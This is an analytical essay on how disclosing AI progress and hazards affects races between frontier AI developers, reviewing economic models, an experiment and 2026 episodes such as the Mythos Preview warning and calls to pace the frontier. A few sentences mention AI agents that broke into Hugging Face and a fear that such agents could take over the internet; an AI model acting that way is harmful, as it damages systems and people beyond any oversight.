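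News of progress can also show that a goal is achievable. Ding describes a model by Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) in which announcing a milestone encourages rivals by showing that the project is feasible, but discourages them by showing that the company announcing it is further ahead. The model's companies announce a milestone when they expect the discouragement to outweigh the encouragement. In a related paper, Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress persuades a rival to stop its research.

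If companies choose their announcements this way, they would mostly publish news that discourages rivals and withhold news that spurs them on. A law would require them to publish both, so the effect of voluntary announcements is a poor guide to the effect of a mandate. Similarly, in Kocourek's model, a firm reveals a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't revealed one and the research is hard enough to keep the rival behind for some time. The firms in the model do better choosing for themselves than under either secrecy or mandatory disclosure, which gives companies a reason to oppose a mandate even if it would make the public safer.

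Gill (2004) argues in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* that disclosure can also make a rival quit by showing that the discloser is committed to the project. But companies that are behind also have reasons to publish. A 2011 US law began awarding patents to the first to file instead of the first to invent, which put companies that were slow to file at a disadvantage. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025) found in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* that these companies then published more scientific papers in the fields where they lagged. A rival therefore can't assume that the company publishing most is ahead.

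### Learning whether a goal is possible

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project can be solved. A firm that discloses a solution claims the reward for that stage but lets its rival start on the second stage too. The firms disclose a solution if they find it early and hide it if they find it later. If they haven't found one after a long time, they quit.

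A firm that finds a solution late in the race hides it because it hopes its rival is about to give up. A mandatory disclosure law would give the rival the solution and show it that the goal was possible, so the rival would stay in the race. If the capability were dangerous, one more company would then be developing it.

Disclosure can instead make firms more likely to quit when none of them has succeeded. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the first stage is possible, and that if it is, each firm would complete it in two years on average. After two years without success, a firm that knows only its own results would put the chance at 27%. If it knew that its rival had also failed, it would put the chance at 12%. Similarly, some drug companies suspended projects after competitors had to publish their trial results.

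These models measure effort, and less effort doesn't always mean less danger. A company that learns it is behind may drop its most expensive project, or keep it and skip the testing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, gives one reason for optimism. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Disclosing capabilities alone does little to help it catch up, but disclosing methods could help a great deal.

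### An experiment with real people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a simple race and asked them to choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step, while an Unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last.

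Unsafe choices also increased a participant's risk of a setback, which applied only if they won or tied the race. The risk was proportional to their share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

The data supported neither of the experiment's two main preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

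The results about race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after seeing these predictions fail. The main analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest finding is that participants responded to their opponents' choices. If a participant was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next. This result was statistically significant in both full models.

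The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so participants who were behind were more likely to take risks. But this effect was barely significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

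The experiment also didn't test disclosure, because participants in every group could respond to their opponent's moves and only the maximum risk varied. A better test would hide the opponent's position from some pairs and compare them with the rest. The setback fell only on the participant who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm rivals and the public. Still, participants responded strongly to their opponent's last move, and they were also more likely to switch to Safe after a Safe move, which suggests that seeing a rival's moves can encourage caution as well as recklessness.

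### Do rivals already race as hard as they can?

Some supporters of disclosure reply that news about who is ahead will change little, because AI companies are already racing about as hard as they can. They add that serious competitors will find out anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. For example, Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project, the United States' wartime atomic bomb programme, while most of Congress did not know about it.

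If the reply is right, it is a fairly strong argument for capability disclosure. A company already at full speed can't go faster when it gets bad news, but it could slow down if the news is good. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But good news doesn't always slow a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become clear that Germany would lose the war.

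There is some evidence that companies are not already pursuing every line of research as fast as they can. Ding reports that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The company may not have increased its total spending, but it clearly had people and computers it could reassign. If a rumour about mathematics can prompt such a shift, a verified report of a dangerous new capability probably could too.

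News that a competitor has made a large advance can also help a company raise the money to move faster. Frontier developers depend on investors to pay for their chips, and those investors may spend more if they see proof of the advance. People in the industry often hear about such advances informally, so the extra effect of an official report may be small. It would be larger for an advance that a company had kept secret.

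A company that is already spending as fast as it can may still have precautions left to cut, which in Armstrong's terms means its safety is above zero. If it learned that a rival was a week ahead, it could skip a test like Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview without hiring anyone or buying more chips. The claim that rivals already race as hard as they can is therefore more convincing about money and computing power than about safety testing.

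## When a safety warning also reveals progress

A company that warns the public about a dangerous AI capability has usually built a system that has it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to rivals that the company has moved ahead. In the races described in the previous section, rivals either knew each other's capabilities or didn't, but here a rival has to infer them from the warning. In a model published in November 2026, Ding works out when such a warning leads the rival to speed up and whether the public ends up safer.

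### One warning, two audiences

In Ding's model, a laboratory knows how advanced its research is, but its rival doesn't. The laboratory tests its system and may find proof of a hazard, such as an ability to break into widely used software. It can publish the proof or stay silent, but it can't fake it. The warning contains no methods or test scores, so it is hazard disclosure without direct capability disclosure.

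Defenders who see the warning take precautions, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both companies. The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or pursues the laboratory, for instance by bringing forward a training run. Ding's numerical example uses these values (the letters are Ding's and differ from those in the earlier decision rule):

- The chance that the tests reveal a hazard is p = 0.2.
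- If they do, the chance that the laboratory is advanced is q = 0.7. If they don't, it is 0.1.
- When there is a hazard, pursuit adds 0.04 to the probability of an accident.
- A public warning removes 0.03 from that probability.

Pursuit is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory is advanced but still possible to catch, and nothing otherwise. It costs the rival 3, plus another 3 once the hazard is confirmed, because rushing then puts the rival itself in more danger. After a warning, pursuit therefore pays only if the rival thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least

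u = (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6

Without any news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average from pursuit. If it saw proof of a hazard from a laboratory picked at random, it would put the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 0.7, and would gain 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 on average from pursuit. The rival believes the warning and fears the hazard, but the news of progress outweighs that fear.

### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

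Pursuit costs an advanced laboratory 3 and a less advanced one 1, because the advanced one has a more valuable lead to lose. The work of reporting, such as independent validation, has a separate cost that varies between 0 and 12. The benefit of reporting, b, combines the laboratory's own gain from a lower accident risk with any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

At b = 4, the rival pursues after 61% of warnings. A less advanced laboratory then reports a hazard if its reporting cost is below about 3.4, while an advanced one reports only if the cost is below about 2.2. If both find the same hazard and face a cost of 3, only the less advanced laboratory warns the public. Overall, 28% of the less advanced laboratories that find a hazard report it, compared with 18% of the advanced ones.

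The rival allows for this by putting the chance that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced at 60% instead of 70%. That is the threshold at which the rival is indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing. If it always pursued, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that the chance would drop to 44%, and pursuit would no longer be worthwhile. If it never pursued, the chance would return to 70% and pursuit would be worthwhile again. In reality, a 61% chance of pursuit might mean that some rivals have spare computing power and others don't.

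### More reward brings more warnings and more pursuit

If a government rewarded warnings more generously, more laboratories would report, including advanced ones that would otherwise have stayed silent. If the rival behaved as before, the share of advanced laboratories among those reporting would rise above 60%. The rival therefore pursues more often, which deters enough advanced laboratories from reporting to bring the share back down.

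Raising b from 4 to 7 increases the share of all projects that end in a public warning from 4.2% to 7.7%, but it also makes pursuit certain. Compared with having no warnings, warnings lower the probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points at b = 4 and raise it by 0.077 points at b = 7. An official who checked only that the warnings were accurate and came from a similar mix of laboratories would notice almost no change, because the share from advanced laboratories rises only from 60% to 61%.

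A modest reward helps. The best value of b in the example is about 2.5, where warnings lower the risk by 0.039 points. When b is above 4.95, warnings do more harm than good. These changes are small compared with the example's 3.6% chance of an accident without warnings.

Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk if there is no outside reward. The laboratory would suffer in an accident too, so it reports only when the protection outweighs the danger from pursuit. Without a reward, however, fear of pursuit could keep every laboratory silent. The proof also assumes that the laboratory cares about all the accidents its warning could prevent or cause. A company whose warning protects its own customers, while pursuit endangers strangers, could publish a warning that does more harm than good. The no-reward condition rarely holds either, because publicity is a reward and most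 companies that warn about a powerful model get some.

### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose a laboratory can instead warn defenders confidentially, without its rival finding out. Ding assumes that a confidential warning reaches fewer defenders and lowers the accident probability by 0.02 instead of 0.03. At b = 4, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, while all the less advanced ones continue to warn publicly.

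When laboratories can also report confidentially, the chance that a rival pursues after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%. An advanced laboratory values the confidential channel 0.25 less than a public warning, and pursuit lowers its payoff by 3, so it switches to the confidential channel if the chance of pursuit exceeds 0.25/3, or about 8%. If all advanced laboratories switched, the rival would have no reason to pursue, since public warnings would come only from less advanced laboratories, and the advanced ones would then prefer public warnings again. Because pursuit is less likely, more laboratories report the hazards they find, including 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others. The reduction in accident risk rises from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

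### If the law required every report

When reporting is compulsory, a laboratory can't choose whether to disclose a hazard, so its rival no longer has a reason to discount a warning. Ding notes that a rival who saw every proven hazard would put the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 70% and pursue every time. Ding doesn't calculate how this would affect accidents. The calculations that follow extend Ding's example and are not Ding's own.

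If every hazard becomes public, the accident probability rises by 0.2 × (0.04 − 0.03) = 0.002, or 0.20 percentage points. If every hazard is reported confidentially to defenders, it falls by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.40 points. The last two rows of the table show these results, and the other rows are Ding's.

| Reporting rule | Chance of pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
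|---|---|---|
| Voluntary and public, no outside reward | 11% | −0.020 |
| Voluntary and public, best reward | 38% | −0.039 |
| Voluntary and public, b = 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| Voluntary and public, b = 7 | 100% | +0.077 |
| Voluntary, b = 4, with a confidential channel | 8% | −0.159 |
| Compulsory and public | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compulsory and confidential | No public warning | −0.40 |

Whether compulsory public reports raise or lower the risk depends on how much defenders can do with them. If a public warning reduced the accident probability by more than 0.04, the rule would lower the risk even if pursuit were certain. With a reduction of 0.05, for example, the rule would lower the risk by 0.20 points instead of raising it. The reduction would have to exceed 0.06 for public reports to lower the risk more than the confidential rule does.

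The result also depends on how much the rival would lose in an accident. In Ding's example, it loses 100. If it lost more than 125, the threshold u would rise above 0.7, and the rival would keep to its schedule even after a compulsory public report. The reporting rule would then lower the risk by 0.60 points. Heavier liability for accidents could therefore make public hazard reports safe to require.

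A compulsory warning might also do less harm if it revealed how advanced the laboratory was. The rival would then pursue only the advanced laboratories, which are 70% of those with a hazard, and risk would change by 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.03), a fall of 0.04 percentage points. But if the law made every laboratory reveal its progress, with or without a hazard, the rival would also pursue advanced laboratories that had found nothing dangerous. In the example, this would add 0.08 points, for a net rise of 0.04 points.

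These calculations assume that companies look for hazards just as hard under a mandate, though some may test less so that they have less to report. They also assume that confidential reports stay confidential. If the rival learned of more than half of them and pursued the research each time, confidential reporting would raise the risk too.

The confidential rule also works only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. California's incident reports might not, since the law doesn't authorise the state to share them with other companies.

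### Which hazards defenders can fix in private

Software flaws suit confidential reports because a program's maintainers can often fix them before anyone else hears of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company told maintainers first about flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, and published details only of those they had already fixed. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but Anthropic can later use it to show that it had the description when it published the hash.

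Weak cryptography is harder to fix in private, because everyone who uses it has to replace it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the government had publicly urged a faster move to newer standards.

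The two companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, a rival will find it harder to work out how far behind it is. But any developer that had doubted whether AI could find such weaknesses now knows that both companies' models have done it. The companies presumably accepted revealing this because a purely confidential warning couldn't have moved the whole internet to new standards.

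### When rivals think a warning is exaggerated

Ding assumes that rivals can trust the proof. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines what happens when rivals suspect manipulation, since a company could gain by frightening its competitors into slowing down. The paper models two laboratories, each with a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

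The laboratories may end up in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Each fears losing its place in the race and so sets too high a threshold of risk for acting, which means even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. The paper also finds that a laboratory can undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing selectively to make a danger look more severe. A warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

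An invented example shows how much verification can matter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger. It expects a competitor to issue a warning whenever the danger is real, and an exaggerated warning half the time when it isn't. After a warning, the rival should put the chance of real danger at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. If the rival can detect four out of five exaggerated warnings, a warning that passes its checks raises the figure to 71%.

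Combining the two models suggests a worse outcome than either does alone. A rival may believe that a laboratory has made progress but doubt that the result is dangerous. In Ding's example, if the rival thought there was only a 50% chance that the hazard was real, its expected extra cost from rushing would be 1.5 instead of 3, and the threshold for pursuit would fall from 0.6 to 0.45.

The rivals best able to check a warning about a new capability are often those with nearly as capable a model. They also have the best chance of catching up, and so the most reason to try. An independent evaluator could make the warning credible to companies further behind, but the warning would still reveal the developer's progress.

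A real accident would reduce doubt about whether a danger exists, but it might not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a limited disaster does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first when the winner takes nearly everything. The disaster can even speed developers up if each rates its own odds above its rival's. According to the paper, a disaster is likely to help only if it is bad enough to make governments change what developers stand to gain or lose, for instance through liability.

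### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning of 7 April 2026 is the closest real case to the one Ding models. The company announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It kept the model from general release but gave access to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

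The announcement also included benchmark results, so rivals didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the hazard alone. Some probably knew about it already. On 26 March, 12 days before the warning, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left where anyone could read it. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking ability.

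OpenAI's next moves built on work that began before the warning, so their timing doesn't show that they were a response to it. Two days after the warning, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, which must already have been in development. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that on 14 April OpenAI expanded its programme for security professionals to thousands of people and gave those in the highest tiers a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions. That programme dated from February. Giving defenders more access also isn't clearly pursuit in Ding's sense, which means rushing research in a way that makes accidents more likely.

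OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then matched Mythos Preview in hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute saw this as part of a wider trend of hacking ability emerging as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Progress had also been speeding up before the warning. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. OpenAI could well have reached the same level at about the same time if Anthropic had said nothing.

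Suspicion of the warning is better documented. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the way Anthropic presented it "fear-based marketing". The UK's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. So the warning had substance, though Anthropic may still have gained commercially from making it.

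The case can't show how often companies stay silent, because unreported hazards leave no public record. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with compulsory, confidential logs of companies' tests, held by an oversight body or outside evaluator. The comparison would show whether advanced developers report less often.

### OpenAI's response to a rumour

The Navier–Stokes effort mentioned earlier is clearer evidence of a company reacting to a rival's progress. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It launched an effort on all the open ones the same day. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI executives put the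 cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI credits both the rumour and the sudden improvement of a new internal model, which it had been training since 28 August. It also chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved a related problem, the Euler equations without any outside force.

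Tristan Buckmaster, one of the two mathematicians whose work had started the rumour, gives a different account. He told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after learning of the pair's work. If he is right, the rumour redirected an existing project instead of starting one, but in both accounts OpenAI changed its plans within days of hearing about a competitor. Scientific American also reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced the company's proof.

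The rumour was also wrong. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had solved a version of the Euler problem, which isn't one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI contacted them after finishing its own proof, believing they had solved Navier–Stokes too. An accurate announcement from the pair would have corrected the mistake, though it might have prompted a similar effort.

The episode supports only part of Ding's argument. Nobody had warned that solving the equations was dangerous, so OpenAI had no confirmed hazard to weigh against its wish to catch up. It might have been slower to put 10,000 agents to work on a problem that a rival had just shown to be dangerous.

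## How visibility lets rivals slow down together

OpenAI changed its plans within days of hearing a rumour about a competitor's progress. Companies that speed up when they think a rival is advancing might also slow down when they can see one holding back. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said they wanted to go more slowly but could not do so alone. Disclosure could help if it shows each company what the others are doing early enough for it to respond.

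### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down together. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*.

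The July letter from AI companies' employees, "Pacing the Frontier", calls for an international effort but not a stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Amodei signed it, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In its endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", so the endorsement didn't commit the company to slowing down yet.

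In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. In his view, an extra year or two would give researchers time to learn from current models' failures.

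Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check that a company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators had begun work by November, when Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). In September, six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

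The media scholar Dave Karpf doubts that the industry can police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A company in that position would gain from any agreement that froze everyone's place. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank, whereas METR can't punish Anthropic. But rivals might punish a company themselves by speeding up when they learn that it has broken its word.

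### A model of racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show when that threat is enough to make two profit-seeking firms slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed of development at each moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can strike, at a rate λ called the hazard, and permanently end both firms' profits.

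Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how fast its rival's progress reduces that profit. In the model, α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a firm values profit that arrives later.

Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding capability to the speed at which safety work advances. Two firms that start level with safety and pace from then on face no risk. If the hazard is the same at any distance ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

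- **Racing only:** λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).
- **Both possible:** λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- **Pacing only:** λ is above (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms prefer to race, even when they can see each other's work. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to.

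In this example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.75. The table shows the value of a firm's future profits relative to its starting profit, under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, if each firm makes one choice and never changes it.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Firm races | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Racing is the better choice in both columns, yet both firms do better if they both slow down (0.40 each) than if they both race (0.36 each). This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. The firms can escape it if they see each other's progress and respond, because a firm that starts racing can then expect the 0.44 only until its rival notices and does the same.

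### How long a rival can race unseen

A firm may keep a new model to itself for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a fixed lag, L. A firm that secretly races throughout this lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) over a rival that paces. The rival then finds out and races too, but it never catches up.

Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.40 in the example. Racing against a rival that responds after a lag of L is worth

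1/A − e^(−AL)(1/A − 1/B), where A = 1.5 + λ and B = 2 + λ

With a hazard of 0.75, breaking away is worth 0.38 if the lag is 0.1, so both firms keep pacing. If the lag is 0.5, breaking away is worth 0.42, and the firms stop pacing. Pacing and breaking away are worth the same when the lag is about 0.27. This is L*, the longest lag at which the firms can keep pacing.

| Hazard λ | Value of racing if the rival responds at once | Value of racing if the rival never responds | Longest lag that allows pacing, L* |
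|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.53 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | No limit |

The example can't show whether a report every 90 days would be frequent enough, because its units of time are not calibrated to years. Two firms that race side by side multiply their profits by 2.7 in one unit, which might take a fast-growing AI company about a year. But they also value profit one unit away at only 5% of profit today, and an ordinary company applies such a steep discount only to profit decades away.

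In the model, faster disclosure would matter only when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. At a hazard of 0.4, the firms race however well they can see each other, and at 1 or more, they can pace without seeing each other at all. Between those levels, visibility makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. With any lag, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race from the start, meaning that neither would gain by changing course alone.

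Firms respond only to the part of the hazard that falls on them, and to their own estimate of it. A firm that thinks the hazard is 0.4 when it is 0.75 will race even if it gets faster news of its rival, though evidence of the danger might stop it. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took account of losses to the rest of society.

### What makes pacing easier or harder

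If safety advances at 0.6 instead of 0.5 and nothing else changes, the longest tolerable lag, L*, roughly triples at a hazard of 0.75, from 0.27 to 0.83, because a firm that paces gives up less growth. Faster safety research could therefore make up for slow disclosure.

If a firm's own progress becomes more valuable and α rises from 2 to 2.5, L* falls to zero. If a rival's progress becomes more damaging and β rises from 1 to 1.5, L* increases to 0.37, because the firm loses more when its rival responds by racing. This differs from the usual pattern, in which fiercer rivalry makes cooperation harder. Automated AI research probably raises α, since a better model would also help its owner build the next one, so it may make pacing harder.

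The firms must also slow down early enough. If two evenly matched firms' capabilities are already ahead of safety at a hazard of 0.75, they will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.085 units of time. Otherwise they race, because pausing would sacrifice growth while their existing models remained dangerous. If Amodei is right that capabilities are already outrunning safety work, companies that wait for better monitoring may no longer benefit from slowing down by the time they have it.

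A leader also has to give up its lead. Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both pace. In one of their examples, where the hazard grows with distance from safety, a leader that waits for a rival that never slows down gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing. The loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to wait.

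Real companies differ from these firms in ways that mostly make pacing harder. The example has only two firms, and a third that neither could observe might break the arrangement. It also assumes that a hidden AI model is harmless and useless until its release. But the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were running on an unreleased model. A company can also use such a model to speed up its research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than the example allows. Finally, the example assumes that the firms measure each other's capability exactly. With less reliable measurements, a company might mistake a rival's lucky training run for cheating and start a race.

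### Who tells the rival?

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting embedded evaluators such as METR track their internal research. Like confidential reports to a regulator, this tracking would change a rival's behaviour only if the rival learned of the findings.

The evaluator wouldn't have to reveal much, though, because a rival needs to know only whether the company is keeping its promise, as in the neuralese example. A weekly statement could be enough, and a company that kept to the agreed limit would reveal little about its lead. Competitors would have to trust the evaluator and agree on how to measure the limit, and no such measure exists yet.

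Anthropic's unilateral decision to admit evaluators might assure OpenAI that Anthropic isn't racing in secret, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from it. Each firm's temptation to cheat depends on how quickly the other would notice, so a joint slowdown fails if either firm can hide cheating for longer than the threshold L*.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Faster monitoring can make it harder for rivals to stop development. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that choose when to stop and can't start again once they have. Development creates the danger, which disappears once both have stopped. Each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. Beyond a certain level of danger, both would like to stop together, but neither wants to stop first, because its rival would gain ground until it learned of the stop.

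If the news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In one numerical example, this can happen when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. If the news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each is tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. As long as each knows that the other is rational, this does little harm, because their overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

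The temptation does more damage when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. In the paper's example, the effect of faster news is then uneven:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Firms willing to stop may do so at the same moment, or race |
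| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | Both firms always race |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

If it takes a long time to confirm that a rival has stopped, a firm that waits for confirmation runs a large risk, so it might as well stop at the agreed time. A moderate delay lowers that risk enough to make waiting tempting, and when both firms wait, neither stops. With a very short delay, a firm loses little by stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement.

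This is probably not a strong reason to avoid disclosure. With the paper's numbers, faster news does this harm only if firms think there is about a 7% to 12% chance that their rival would stop. Firms with more trust than that don't pass through the middle row of the table. Other numbers would give a different range. The model also doesn't let a firm restart. Real companies can return to the race if they see a rival carry on, which makes stopping first less risky. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time, and a longer lag only makes pacing harder.

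### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to slow down together also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

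Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The subscribers' suspicion has a sound basis in economics. Firms that can see each other's prices can keep them high without ever meeting, because each knows the others will quickly match a cut. Companies that can see each other's research can slow down together in much the same way. A disclosure rule that helps them slow dangerous research could also help them slow harmless research that their customers want.

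In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger is the firms' only reason to slow down together, because the model assumes that α is larger than β, which means both firms earn more by advancing together. If β were larger than α, each firm's progress would reduce its rival's profit by more than it increased its own. Both would then gain from a joint slowdown even if the technology were perfectly safe. Some spending on frontier AI may well be like this, with companies buying chips mainly to avoid falling behind.

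A disclosure law would probably carry less legal risk than private talks, because a company that publishes what the law requires hasn't made an agreement with anyone. Its rivals could read the reports and set their own pace. An explicit limit on progress would be clearer and easier to verify, but Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

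### Inspectors inside laboratories

American companies may be unwilling to slow down if Chinese ones continue, so visibility may have to extend across borders. Many people think this would require hardware that can verify how a country uses its chips without revealing its secrets. Such hardware isn't ready, and a determined government might fake the readings.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records, and AI systems could help the inspectors search them.

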